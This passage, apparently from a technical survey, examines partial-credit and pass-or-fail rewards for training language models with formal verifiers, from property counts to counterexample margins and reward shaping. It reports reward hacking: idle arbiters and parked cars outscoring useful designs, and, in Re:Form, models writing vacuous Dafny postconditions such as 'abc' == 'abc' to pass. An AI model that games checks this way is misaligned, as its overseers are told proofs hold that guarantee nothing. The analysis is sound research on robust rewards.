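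5. The model checker NuSMV tests the product automaton against each of 15 traffic rules in temporal logic, from every possible initial state.

Before training, the model answered the right-turn task by saying to check for a car from the left, then for a pedestrian on the right, and then turn. NuSMV found a run in which the light went back to red and a car arrived from the left while the controller was checking for pedestrians. The controller then turned in front of the car without checking the left again. Yang and colleagues argue that a human reviewer could easily miss this case.

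Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, with the answer that satisfies more rules marked as preferred. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other without a separate reward model. DPO uses only the order within a pair, so an answer that meets 12 rules is preferred in the same way whether the other meets 11 or three.

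The share of rules satisfied rose from 60 percent to above 90 percent, and increased on both the training tasks and tasks outside the training set. Yang and colleagues also ran the controllers in a driving simulator, where each of the five rules they reported held more often after training.

These results depend on the road model as well as the controller. If the model leaves out something that can happen on a real road, a controller may satisfy a rule in NuSMV and break it in traffic. The count also covers only what the rules mention. Before training, the answer for a left turn included waiting for oncoming traffic, and its controller failed one rule. After training, the answer was to turn if the left-turn light is green and otherwise stop, and its controller passed all 15. The rules about oncoming cars apply only when that light is not green.

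### Property counts for hardware

Yang and colleagues' method seems to have had no direct successors. Hardware design would be an obvious place to apply it, because engineers already write circuit requirements as lists of assertions and check them formally. But no training run published in 2025 or 2026 appears to reward a hardware design for the number of properties a verifier proves.

*QiMeng-SALV* (2025) comes close to counting the properties that hold. It describes training on circuits in the Verilog language, with credit for each output signal that matches a reference circuit. It extracts the code behind particular signals for preference training, so a circuit with one wrong output can still supply good examples. The method in *Insights from Verification* (2025) rewards Verilog code for its results on a testbench, a set of simulated tests. The system in *Veri-Sure* (2026) does check assertions,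 but uses violations only as hints for repairing a circuit. A language model derives the specifications behind those assertions, so the final decision still depends on a testbench.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, put formal checks into the training reward, but their model writes properties instead of circuits, translating English requirements into SystemVerilog assertions. For each assertion, a checker assumes a reference and tries to prove the model's version, then does the reverse.

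| Relation to the reference | Reward |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | 1.0 |
| Weaker: it follows from the reference | 0.6 |
| Stronger: the reference follows from it | 0.4 |
| Valid syntax, but the checker cannot decide | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0 |

If the reference requires an acknowledgement within one to three cycles, a version that allows five cycles is weaker, and one that requires it in the next cycle is stronger. This comparison gives a grade within a single property, like the grades of Katz and Peled.

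The benefit for reinforcement learning was small. On 79 human-written requirements, the starting model's first attempt was correct 70.9 percent of the time, and the best of eight GRPO configurations reached 74.7 percent. Distillation, which trains the model to imitate a larger model's word probabilities, reached 78.8 percent when the checker's verdicts decided which attempts to learn from and how heavily to weight them. On 300 machine-written requirements, the figures were 83.3, 83.7 and 87.0 percent. The confidence intervals overlap. When Zou and colleagues scored the GRPO models with the training checker, none produced more equivalent assertions than the starting model.

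Zou and colleagues use a reference because checking an assertion against the circuit alone can fail to distinguish correct assertions from incorrect ones. When they swapped the two sides of the implications in 50 correct assertions, this check gave the swapped versions the same average reward as the originals. *Re:Form* describes a similar remedy for the weak specifications that its model had learned to write, giving an extra reward to specifications at least as precise as the reference. However, Zou and colleagues' scale still gives partial credit to trivial assertions. By their definitions, an assertion that is always true earns 0.6 because it follows from any reference, and one that is always false earns 0.4 because it implies any reference.

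### The arbiter that never grants access

An arbiter that always keeps both grants off satisfies all four safety properties from the list above. The clients never hold the bus at the same time, neither has a grant without a request, and neither has one in the first cycle. The circuit fails only the liveness property, so it scores 4/5 despite being useless.

Another arbiter serves every request but leaves each grant on for one cycle after the request ends. It waits for that cycle to pass before it serves the other client, so the two grants never overlap. This design is much closer to working than the idle arbiter, but it scores 3/5 because it violates the second and third requirements. If a GRPO group contains one idle arbiter and three of these, the idle one has the highest reward, so training moves the policy towards circuits that do nothing.

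The traffic rules of Yang and colleagues have the same weakness. A car that never moves satisfies all nine safety rules and the three liveness rules that require it to stop eventually. It fails only the other three liveness rules, which require it to move, so it scores 12/15, or 80 percent. Training started from 60 percent, so a parked car would have been the preferred answer in a pair with a typical early answer.

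The trained model scored more than 90 percent, which is higher than a model could get by parking, so it did not simply learn to park. The simulator results are weaker evidence of good driving because a parked car would satisfy all five of the rules reported there.

### Vacuity checks

Two of the idle arbiter's four passes are vacuously true. The formula □(gnt₀ → req₀) restricts what happens during a grant, and the idle arbiter never issues one. A vacuity check detects this by using the model checker to test whether the condition before the arrow ever holds. If □¬gnt₀ is true, the property gets no credit. Katz and Peled build a similar check into their fitness for properties of the form □(P → ◇Q). They grade only the runs in which P happens, and usually give a score of 0 if there are none.

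With this check, the idle arbiter drops from 4/5 to 2/5. It keeps credit for never granting the bus to both clients, but only because the author wrote that property as □¬(gnt₀ ∧ gnt₁). The check would reject the equivalent □(gnt₀ → ¬gnt₁), because its condition never arises. A broader test replaces one part of a formula with arbitrary values and checks whether the property could then fail. This test rejects both versions, because gnt₀ is always off and replacing gnt₁ makes no difference. The idle arbiter then scores 1/5, for the first-cycle requirement, which it satisfies as well as a correct design does.

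Even the broader test is easy to pass. An arbiter that grants each client one request and then shuts down forever triggers every condition at least once, so it satisfies the four safety properties non-vacuously and scores 4/5 again.

### Weights, tiers and required properties

Another remedy is to give the liveness property more influence on the score. The table compares five scoring rules on the idle arbiter, the arbiter with late releases, and an arbiter that always leaves both grants on, which satisfies only the liveness property.

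| Scoring rule | Never grants | Releases late | Always grants both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| No credit for liveness unless all safety properties hold | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| No credit if the condition of an implication never arises | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Liveness has four times the weight of a safety property | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| No credit for anything unless liveness holds | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

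Putting safety first favors the idle arbiter. Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, use this order to guard against the opposite shortcut, in which two processes may enter the critical section whenever they like, so neither has to wait and the liveness properties hold trivially.

Their 2008 system avoids rewarding idle programs by combining this order with the vacuity check. It arranges the properties in four tiers and gives 0 to every tier after the first one that is not fully satisfied. Only one of the seven properties in the harder versions is a safety property. On a plain count, a program in which neither process ever enters the critical section would satisfy three of the seven, two of them vacuously. With the tiers and the vacuity check, the program gets credit for one, or about 14 points out of 100 before the deduction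 for length.

Making liveness a requirement for any credit is the most reliable protection against an idle design, and it also rejects the arbiter that shuts down after two grants. But if every attempt in a group fails the liveness property, every score is 0 and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Giving liveness a larger weight instead keeps some of the learning signal, but someone has to choose the weight. Equal weights are also a choice, and they tend to favour the properties that are easiest to satisfy.

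### Properties that overlap

The count also depends on how the author divides the requirements into properties. Four of the 15 traffic rules cover a right turn in front of a car from the left. One forbids right turns when there is a car from the left or a pedestrian on the right, and another forbids turns in either direction when there is a car from the left. Two more forbid the same right turn, one when the light is not green and the other when there is a stop sign. A controller that learns to wait for the car can therefore gain up to four points, while one that learns not to drive straight at a pedestrian gains one.

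A model checker or solver can find some of this overlap before training by testing whether one property implies another. The rule about cars and pedestrians implies both of the narrower rules, so the author could drop them. The two general rules still both ban turning right in front of the car, although neither implies the other. To count that ban once, the author has to split the two rules into three: no right turn with a car from the left, no left turn with a car from the left, and no right turn with a pedestrian on the right.

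Sometimes the overlap between properties is intentional. In Johnson's first problem, a machine that must reset after serving coffee also satisfies three easier statements: that it can reset after coffee, that it can reach the coffee state and that it can reach the reset state. Meeting the hardest statement therefore earns four points out of eight. Removing the easier statements would eliminate the repeated credit, but it would also remove the steps that Johnson added to help the search satisfy the hardest one.

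## The case for using counterexamples to measure how wrong a program is

A property count gives zero for a broken speed limit, whether the car went slightly over it once or drove too fast all day. A counterexample includes the car's speeds, which can be used to tell these cases apart. Some researchers compute a score from the values in a counterexample, so two programs that fail the same property can get different rewards. The score doesn't require a reference proof or a list of easier properties, and it can have many more levels than a count of two or three postconditions.

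Three different measures go by the name of "how wrong a program is", and they can rank the same programs in different orders.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stored cases | Counterexamples from earlier failures that a new candidate handles | 8 of 10 |
| Margin | The distance between a measured value and the limit it breaks | −2 for a speed of 12 when the limit is 10 |
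| Clean depth | Steps that a bounded check completes before it finds a violation | 6 of 20 |

### Learning from refuted guesses

The share of stored cases comes from counterexample-guided synthesis, a way of searching for a program or an invariant by guessing, checking and remembering the failures. Wu, Tsukada and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Heuristics for Template-based CEGIS of Loop Invariants with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it finds loop invariants:

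1. A synthesizer proposes a candidate that agrees with every counterexample in its store.
2. A validator, usually an SMT solver, checks the candidate against the three obligations for a loop.
3. If the candidate meets all three, the search ends. Otherwise the validator returns a counterexample, which the synthesizer stores before guessing again.

The synthesizer works only with the stored cases, not the obligations. It often fills in a template such as a·x + b·y ≥ c, using a solver to find values of a, b and c that satisfy every case. If no values work, it moves to a more expressive template.

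Each obligation produces its own kind of counterexample. An entry counterexample is a starting state that the invariant must include. A preservation counterexample is a pair of states, one before and one after a single pass through the loop, and an invariant that includes the first must include the second. An exit counterexample is a state in which the loop has stopped and the postcondition is false, so the invariant must exclude it. In `Sum`, the method that adds up the integers below n, the state n = 3, i = 4, s = 6 is an exit counterexample.

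This procedure gives no partial credit, since a candidate that contradicts a single stored case never reaches the validator. A neural network can't guarantee that its guesses agree with every case. *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification* (Si, Dai and colleagues, 2018) therefore rewarded a network for the share of cases its guess handled.

### The reward in Code2Inv

Code2Inv builds an invariant one comparison at a time, joining the comparisons with "and" or "or". One of the two parts of its reward comes from a quick check after each comparison, which looks for missing variables, simple contradictions and trivial formulas such as e == e. A failure earns −4 and ends the attempt, and a pass earns 0.5.

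The second part scores the finished invariant. Let ce_pre, ce_inv and ce_post be the stored counterexamples for entry, preservation and exit, and let pass_pre, pass_inv and pass_post be those that the candidate handles. If the candidate has not produced a new counterexample, its reward is

$$\frac{|pass_{pre}|}{|ce_{pre}|}+\frac{|pass_{inv}|}{|ce_{inv}|}+\frac{|pass_{post}|}{|ce_{post}|}$$

When this sum reaches its maximum of 3, Code2Inv sends the candidate to the SMT solver Z3. If Z3 accepts it, the search is over. If Z3 returns a new counterexample, Code2Inv stores it and recalculates the reward as a staged sum:

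$$\frac{|pass_{pre}|}{|ce_{pre}|}+[pass_{pre}=ce_{pre}]\frac{|pass_{inv}|}{|ce_{inv}|}+[pass_{pre}=ce_{pre}][pass_{inv}=ce_{inv}]\frac{|pass_{post}|}{|ce_{post}|}$$

The brackets again stand for 1 or 0. Preservation cases therefore count only once the candidate handles every entry case, and exit cases count only once it handles every entry and preservation case. The store holds up to 100 counterexamples, and scoring begins when it has at least five.

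Suppose that the store for `Sum` contains these six cases:

- on entry, i = 0 and s = 0, once with n = 0 and once with n = 5
- a pass with n = 1 that takes i = 0, s = 0 to i = 1, s = 0, and one with n = 3 that takes i = 1, s = 0 to i = 2, s = 1
- on exit, n = 3, i = 4, s = 6, and n = 2, i = 2, s = 5

| Candidate invariant | Entry | Preservation | Exit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 0 and n ≥ 0 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2 |
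| i ≥ 0 and s = i(i−1)/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| i ≥ 0, i ≠ 4 and s = i(i−1)/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 3 |
| 0 ≤ i ≤ n and s = i(i−1)/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 3 |

The score separates the candidate invariant that lacks only the upper bound from one that constrains almost nothing, which the verifier's error message could not do. But the candidate that constrains almost nothing still gets two thirds of the maximum score. The third candidate gets the maximum by excluding the one value of i that appears in the stored failure.

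Z3 would reject that candidate, for example with a pass that takes i = 3, s = 3 to i = 4, s = 6 when n = 5. The candidate now handles two of three preservation cases, so its staged reward is 1 + 2/3 = 1.67. If the network proposes the same invariant again, its total is still below 3, so Code2Inv does not call Z3 and uses the plain sum, 1 + 2/3 + 1 = 2.67. The reward rises by a whole point although the invariant is unchanged, and it now exceeds the 2.5 for the candidate that only needs an upper bound.

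The early reward has a similar flaw. Code2Inv doesn't discount later rewards, so four extra comparisons that pass the quick check add 2 points. That is more than the gap between a reward of 2.67 and the reward for a correct invariant. A cap on the number of comparisons limits this padding.

### Code2Inv's results and its benchmark

Si and colleagues tested Code2Inv on 133 small C programs, each with one loop and one assertion. With 12 hours per program, it found invariants for 106, while the best of three earlier systems found 100. In this test the network started untrained on each program, so the reward guided the search for that program's invariant instead of training the network to find invariants in general.

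Without counterexamples, Code2Inv solved 94 programs instead of 106, and the largest number of Z3 calls on any program rose from 276 to about 147,000. Much of the increase in calls probably comes from losing a filter, because when Code2Inv has stored counterexamples, it sends Z3 only candidates that handle all of them. Removing the counterexamples removes both this filter and the graded reward, so the comparison can't show how much the reward contributed.

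The benchmark later turned out to be easy, and partly faulty. Ryan, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *CLN2INV*, found that nine of the programs break their own assertions on some inputs, so no tool could solve them. Their system solved the other 124 in an average of 1.1 seconds. With its learning switched off, it still solved 91 through simple analysis of the code, one more than Code2Inv solved in their one-hour rerun. Laurent and Platzer (2022), in *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies*, solved every problem with a generic search strategy and no learned guidance. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning models combined with SMT solvers also solved the whole set. Code2Inv showed that a network can learn from the share of stored cases, but this benchmark gives little idea of how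 the reward would work on hard programs.

### Fitting only the stored cases

The invariant with i ≠ 4 overfits, meaning that it matches the known cases but fails on others. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, when they asked language models to infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The models saw labeled example strings and received counterexamples after each wrong guess. In early trials, the models often wrote expressions that were too specific or needlessly complicated.

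Liu and colleagues give each attempt a repair score:

$$\tfrac12\,[\text{the expression compiles}] + \tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{\text{stored examples misclassified}}{\text{stored examples}}\right)$$

An expression that lists every positive example so far gets the full score of 1. To discourage such answers, Liu and colleagues tell the model to prefer simple expressions and limit their length and nesting. They also group counterexamples. The pattern S[0-9]#run stands for ten strings, and a candidate handles it only if it accepts all ten, so adding S2#run as a special case earns no credit. On the hardest tasks in their two collections, the whole method raised the success rate from 3.2 to 38.1 percent in one and from 38.9 to 74.1 percent in the other. The method uses the score only to pick the best of several retries, not to train the model.

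Another remedy is to score candidates on counterexamples that the policy could not have fitted, by collecting new ones throughout training or keeping some hidden. Code2Inv does part of this by calling Z3 whenever a candidate has a perfect score. However, a candidate that scores just below the maximum does not trigger this call and can keep most of its reward.

### Margins

Stored cases give a yes or no for each case. A margin uses the numbers inside a single run. The standard definition comes from signal temporal logic, which applies the temporal operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to quantities such as speed or temperature, often within a time window. Alongside the usual true or false, it assigns each formula φ a number ρ at each time t:

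$$\rho(x \le c,\ t) = c - x(t)$$

$$\rho(\varphi \land \psi,\ t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t)\big)$$

$$\rho(\square_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

$$\rho(\lozenge_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

The margin of "or" is the larger of the two margins, and "not" changes the sign. A positive result means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative result means the run violates it. "Always" takes the minimum margin over the run because one bad moment is enough to break it, while "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment is enough to satisfy it.

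Two cars each drive for 100 time steps under the rule that speed must never exceed 10. One reaches 12 for a single step and otherwise stays below the limit. The other drives at 10.5 throughout.

| Run | Margin | Steps in violation | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak at 12 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Constant 10.5 | −0.5 | 100 | 50 |

The second run gets the better margin although it never obeys the rule. That ranking is sensible if the danger comes from the highest speed, as on a bend where a vehicle tips over at 11. If every second above the limit adds to the risk, the total excess is a better measure. The minimum margin also reflects only the worst moment, so a controller with ten peaks at 12 gains nothing by removing nine of them. A designer can add the time in violation to the score, but then has to decide how to weigh a second of violation against a unit of speed.

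Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) used the margin as a training objective in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their agent acts in an environment with unknown dynamics, and one version of its task is to maximise the expected margin. Standard Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, maximises a sum of rewards from individual steps, but a margin is a minimum or maximum over a whole run. They therefore replaced the margin with an approximation built from a sum of exponentials, which Q-learning can handle, and demonstrated the method in simulation. The policy was a controller for a physical system, where exceeding a limit by half a unit has an obvious meaning.

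### Units, scale and the wrong kind of closeness

The minimum compares margins in different units. Suppose a car must stay at or below 10 metres per second and keep a gap of at least 5 metres. Run A reaches 11 metres per second with a safe gap, and run B keeps to the speed limit but lets the gap shrink to 3.5 metres. Their minimum margins are −1 and −1.5, so A scores better. Writing the speed limit in kilometres per hour changes A's margin to 36 − 39.6 = −3.6, and B then scores better.

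A policy trained on the second version would learn to protect its speed margin at the expense of its distance margin, only because of the choice of unit. Dividing each margin by a fixed tolerance, such as the excess an engineer would consider serious, removes the units. The specification also has to set the inequalities, because a model that could write its own could turn x ≤ 10 into x/1000 ≤ 0.01 and shrink a violation of 2 to 0.002.

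For ordinary programs, an output can be numerically close to the right one while the code is far from correct. An equation amounts to two inequalities, so its margin is minus the distance between the two sides. For n = 4, `Sum` should return 6. The version with the two lines of its loop body swapped returns 10, for a margin of −4. A method that always returns 7 has a better margin, −1, even though it contains no useful code and the swapped version is one edit away from correct. More inputs help in this case, because at n = 10 the correct result is 45, and the margins are −10 for the swapped version and −38 for the constant.

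Ryan and colleagues avoid some of these problems in CLN2INV by applying a related idea to invariants instead of programs. They replace true and false with continuous truth values between 0 and 1. For t ≥ u the value is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-B(t-u+\epsilon)}}$$

where B sets how steeply the value rises near the boundary and ε shifts the curve slightly. An "and" combines two values with a function called a t-norm, such as their product or their minimum. As ε approaches zero and Bε grows without limit, the results approach ordinary true and false.

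A formula with continuous truth values has a gradient, so CLN2INV can learn its constants directly. The system runs the program on random inputs that satisfy the precondition, records the variables before each pass and after the loop ends, and adjusts the constants until the formula is close to true on every recorded state. For a loop that starts with t = 10 and u = 0, then repeatedly subtracts 1 from t and adds 2 to u, the invariant is 2t + u = 20. CLN2INV then turns the learned formula back into exact logic and passes it to Z3.

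The curve also limits the influence of large violations. With B = 20 and ε = 0.2, the claim that speed is at most 10 has a truth value of about 0.002 at 10.5 and practically zero at 12. But a steep curve barely distinguishes between serious failures, which brings it close to a pass-or-fail score. A formula that is true everywhere would also fit all the recorded states, so the fit alone doesn't establish a useful invariant, and Z3 makes the final decision.

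### Which counterexample the solver returns

A failed obligation usually has many counterexamples, and a solver may return any of them. For the swapped version of `Sum`, the margin at input n is −n, so the program gets −1 if the solver returns n = 1 and −1,000 if it returns n = 1,000. When GRPO compares a group of attempts, two identical programs could receive opposite advantages because the solver returns different counterexamples for them. Clean depth has less of this problem if the checker always looks for the shortest violation.

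Scores are fairer when the checker tests every attempt in the group on the same inputs. If no fixed set of inputs is adequate, the checker can search a bounded range for each attempt's largest violation and score the attempt on that, though this takes more solver time. Averaging over several counterexamples reduces the noise but does not eliminate it.

The values in a counterexample may also be meaningless. *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines a failed proof in the Rust verifier Verus for a method that finds the largest element of an array. The solver returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log. Its suggested state had i = 537 and an array of length 1,681, with most of the elements undetermined. A margin calculated from such a state would carry little information about the program. ExVerus uses a language model to write a small solver query in terms of the original variables. Here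 the query produced an array of two elements, both −1, with i = 1 and max = 0.

### Clean steps before a violation

Bounded model checking looks for violations in runs up to a fixed length. It asks a solver for a sequence of states that starts correctly, follows the program's steps and ends by breaking the property P:

$$\text{Init}(s_0) \land T(s_0,s_1) \land \dots \land T(s_{k-1},s_k) \land \neg P(s_k)$$

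Here T(s, s′) means that the program can move from state s to state s′. If the formula has no solution, no run violates P at step k. The checker increases k until it finds a violation or reaches its bound K. A reward could be d/K, where d is the number of steps completed without a violation. With a bound of 20 cycles, an arbiter that can grant the bus to both clients in cycle 7 but no earlier would earn 6/20, or 0.3.

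One argument for this reward is that a later violation means the program behaves correctly for longer, and the model can raise its score by fixing the earliest fault. But the score depends on when a fault appears, not on how hard it is to repair. An arbiter may need only one small change to handle a rare pattern of requests in cycle 2, but that pattern alone keeps its score at 0.05 because the checker considers every pattern.

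A program can also easily postpone its failure. An arbiter that does nothing for 20 cycles and then grants both clients permanent access earns the full score. Raising the bound only lengthens the delay, although varying it unpredictably makes the right delay harder to learn. Counting completed grants instead of cycles removes the benefit of waiting.

A stronger remedy is k-induction, which tries to extend a bounded result to runs of any length. The checker first shows that the property holds for the first k states of every run. It then tries to prove that any k consecutive states that satisfy the property lead to another state that satisfies it. The delayed arbiter fails the second test for every k at which it passes the first, so it would never earn a bonus reserved for k-induction. As with a loop invariant, a correct program can also fail the second test.

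Clean depth seems to have rarely, if ever, been used as a reward for training language models, though researchers have used bounded checks in other ways. For example, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model proposes loop invariants and a bounded model checker filters out the incorrect ones. Filtering only requires finding violations, so it doesn't matter whether a late violation is better than an early one.

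### Repair feedback in recent language-model work

The language-model systems of 2025 and 2026 that use counterexamples most put them into the prompt or use them to choose between attempts. This fits Ma and colleagues' observation that earlier systems typically used the verifier at inference time, as an acceptance test, a search guide or a filter.

ExVerus combines both uses. When an invariant fails, it gives the language model counterexamples and prompts it for several repairs. It first checks that the counterexamples are genuine by inserting their values into a copy of the loop body and running Verus to see whether the expected failure occurs. It then ranks the repairs by the number of validated counterexamples they block and continues from the best one. The ranking resembles Code2Inv's reward, but ExVerus does not train the model on it.

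Yang and colleagues tested ExVerus on 187 proofs that each needed a change to one invariant. With a single attempt and ten counterexamples, it repaired 106. With one counterexample, it repaired 100, so the extra nine added little. In the version with one counterexample, 71 percent of the repairs that blocked the counterexample passed Verus, compared with 25 percent of those that did not. Checking whether a repair blocked the counterexample therefore helped in choosing among repairs by a model that had no incentive to exploit the check, although nearly three in ten of the repairs that blocked it had another fault.

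*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) comes closer to using counterexamples in training. Its system, TopoVerus, trains a language model with GRPO to write a counterexample, an explanation and a repaired proof in one response. The verifier's part of the reward is still pass or fail. The model also receives a format reward of up to 0.4, before weighting, for including the required sections, such as a program state, an execution trace and a description of the violation. Another graded term compares the repaired invariants with those of a reference proof.

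None of these terms measures how badly the program fails or checks whether the counterexample is real. An invented state in the right format gets the same format reward as a correct one. Sun and colleagues instead rely on indirect credit. If accurate counterexamples lead to more successful repairs, training should make them more common. The model therefore gains little from a convenient counterexample beyond the format reward, but the signal comes from completed proofs, which are rare on the hardest tasks.

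## The case for rewarding only a complete proof

The obligation ratio, the property count and the scores taken from counterexamples all give credit to programs that the verifier has rejected. The opposing view is that these programs should earn nothing, because a verifier guarantees something about a program only when it accepts the whole program. The version of `Sum` with the two lines of its loop body swapped passes five of its six checks but still returns wrong answers. An engineer can't infer anything about this program's output from the fact that Dafny proved five of its six obligations.

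This objection applies only partly to property counts, because each proved property holds regardless of whether the others are proved. But the arbiter that never grants access still scores 4/5.

Partial credit also requires designers to choose numbers that logic does not determine, such as Ma and colleagues' category weights, Katz and Peled's grades, and the credit that Zou and colleagues give for assertions that are too weak or too strong. Each number reflects a designer's opinion about which failures are better, and the policy learns that opinion along with the task.

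A pass-or-fail reward needs no such opinion. Its average is the probability that an attempt verifies, which is what the designer wants to increase. The average of a graded reward has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = P(\text{verifies})\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{verifies}] + P(\text{fails})\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{fails}]$$

A model can raise the second part by failing in ways that score better, without finishing a single additional proof.

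### When extra rewards are harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes action a, moves to state s′ with some probability and receives reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. Reward shaping adds a reward F(s, a, s′) to R to guide the agent.

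Careless reward shaping can change what the agent learns to do. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap whenever it headed towards the goal.

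The remedy is to charge for the way back. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and sets

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With γ = 1, a step from potential 3 to potential 6 earns a shaping reward of 3 and the return step earns −3, so a full circle earns no net shaping reward. By the theorem, R + F and R have the same optimal policies when the shaping has this form.

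The proof takes a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{F} + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

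This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

The potential may depend only on the state, and F must have this form at every step. Without discounting, every policy must also be certain to reach an end state, after which it gets no more reward. The end state must have the same potential, usually zero, however the episode went. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of shaping reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

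### Why credit for a failed attempt falls outside the theorem

Suppose the potential is the obligation ratio and γ = 1. In a repair episode, the ratio rises from 0 to 0.33 and then to 0.67 before the model runs out of turns. The shaping rewards are +0.33 and +0.34. Moving to the end state, where the potential is zero, then costs 0.67, so the total is zero. The same cancellation happens in every episode:

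$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

All attempts at a task start from the same state, so they all get the same total from shaping. Ma and colleagues give GRPO one reward per episode, so potential-based shaping has no effect there. A group of failures would still have equal rewards and advantages of zero. Shaping can help only methods that learn from individual steps, by giving them feedback sooner. For those methods, Klassen suggests a potential close to the reward the agent can still expect from each state, which here is the probability of finishing the proof.

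The designer can give failed episodes different totals only by dropping the final charge. The attempt then keeps its 0.67 as partial credit for the final state. But the potential at the end then depends on how the episode went, so the theorem no longer applies.

A reward that the theorem doesn't cover may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that are harmless in a given task. Ma and colleagues score every verified program above every failed one, so a model that can always complete the proof does best by completing it.

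The conflict arises when success is uncertain. Suppose a model has one submission and two ways to annotate a difficult loop. An ambitious invariant completes the proof 20 percent of the time, for a score of 3, and otherwise scores 0. A cautious set of annotations always scores 0.9 but never completes the proof.

| Strategy | Average graded reward | Average pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious invariant | 0.6 | 0.2 |
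| Cautious annotations | 0.9 | 0 |

The graded reward favours the strategy that never produces a proof. The ambitious invariant would have to succeed more than 30 percent of the time to score higher on average. Raising the score for a complete proof to 10 would lower that threshold to 9 percent, but success rates on hard tasks can be lower still. Ma and colleagues reduce the conflict by keeping the best submission from up to 20 turns, so a model can submit the cautious version first and then try the ambitious one. Measuring how much of the conflict remains in practice requires controlled comparisons of the two rewards.

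Some evidence of this kind of drift comes from ordinary code generation. In *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) trained two models, with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. They call their signal verification feedback, but it comes from unit tests and Ruff, a linter that checks for style problems and likely errors without running the code. They compared rewards based on the tests alone, the linter alone and both together.

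Training with the linter alone could push the models towards shorter programs, which had fewer linter errors but were not reliably more correct. The combined reward reduced this effect and raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by up to 13 percentage points. This is a reason to avoid rewarding an indirect sign of quality on its own, but not to leave such signs out of a reward that also includes the outcome.

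### A pass-or-fail reward that a model gamed

A verifier's verdict is only as informative as the specification it checks against, and in *Re:Form* the model wrote the specification. Yan, Che and colleagues gave the model Dafny code without annotations and asked for the same code with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 examples, then trained them with GRPO on another 4,500.

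The first version of the reward had two parts, a syntax reward for programs that compiled and a verification reward for programs that Dafny proved. Yan and colleagues scored only the finished program. They decided against process supervision, which scores intermediate steps, because it needs more human input and because a theoretical result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggests that rewarding outcomes can work as well. The syntax reward gave a little partial credit, but neither part gave credit for a partly complete proof.

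The models learned to leave out clauses that Dafny might not prove and to add ones that could not fail. One program's postconditions included −1.111 == −1.111 and "abc" == "abc". Another program had a condition ending in `|| true`, which makes the condition always true. For a method that searches a grid for a princess, the reference specification guaranteed that the returned position contains her. The trained model's specification guaranteed only that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than the size of the grid.

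To stop this, Yan and colleagues added a subset reward, which a specification earns if it is at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checks two implications, where "ref" marks the reference and "gen" the model's version:

$$\text{pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \text{pre}_{\text{gen}} \qquad\qquad \text{pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\text{post}_{\text{gen}} \Rightarrow \text{post}_{\text{ref}})$$

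The first check requires the model's version to allow every input that the reference allows. The second requires its postcondition to guarantee at least as much as the reference's does on those inputs. A trivial postcondition fails the second check unless the reference's is trivial too.

The table gives results on 512 held-out programs, in percent. "Strong" means at least as strong as the reference.

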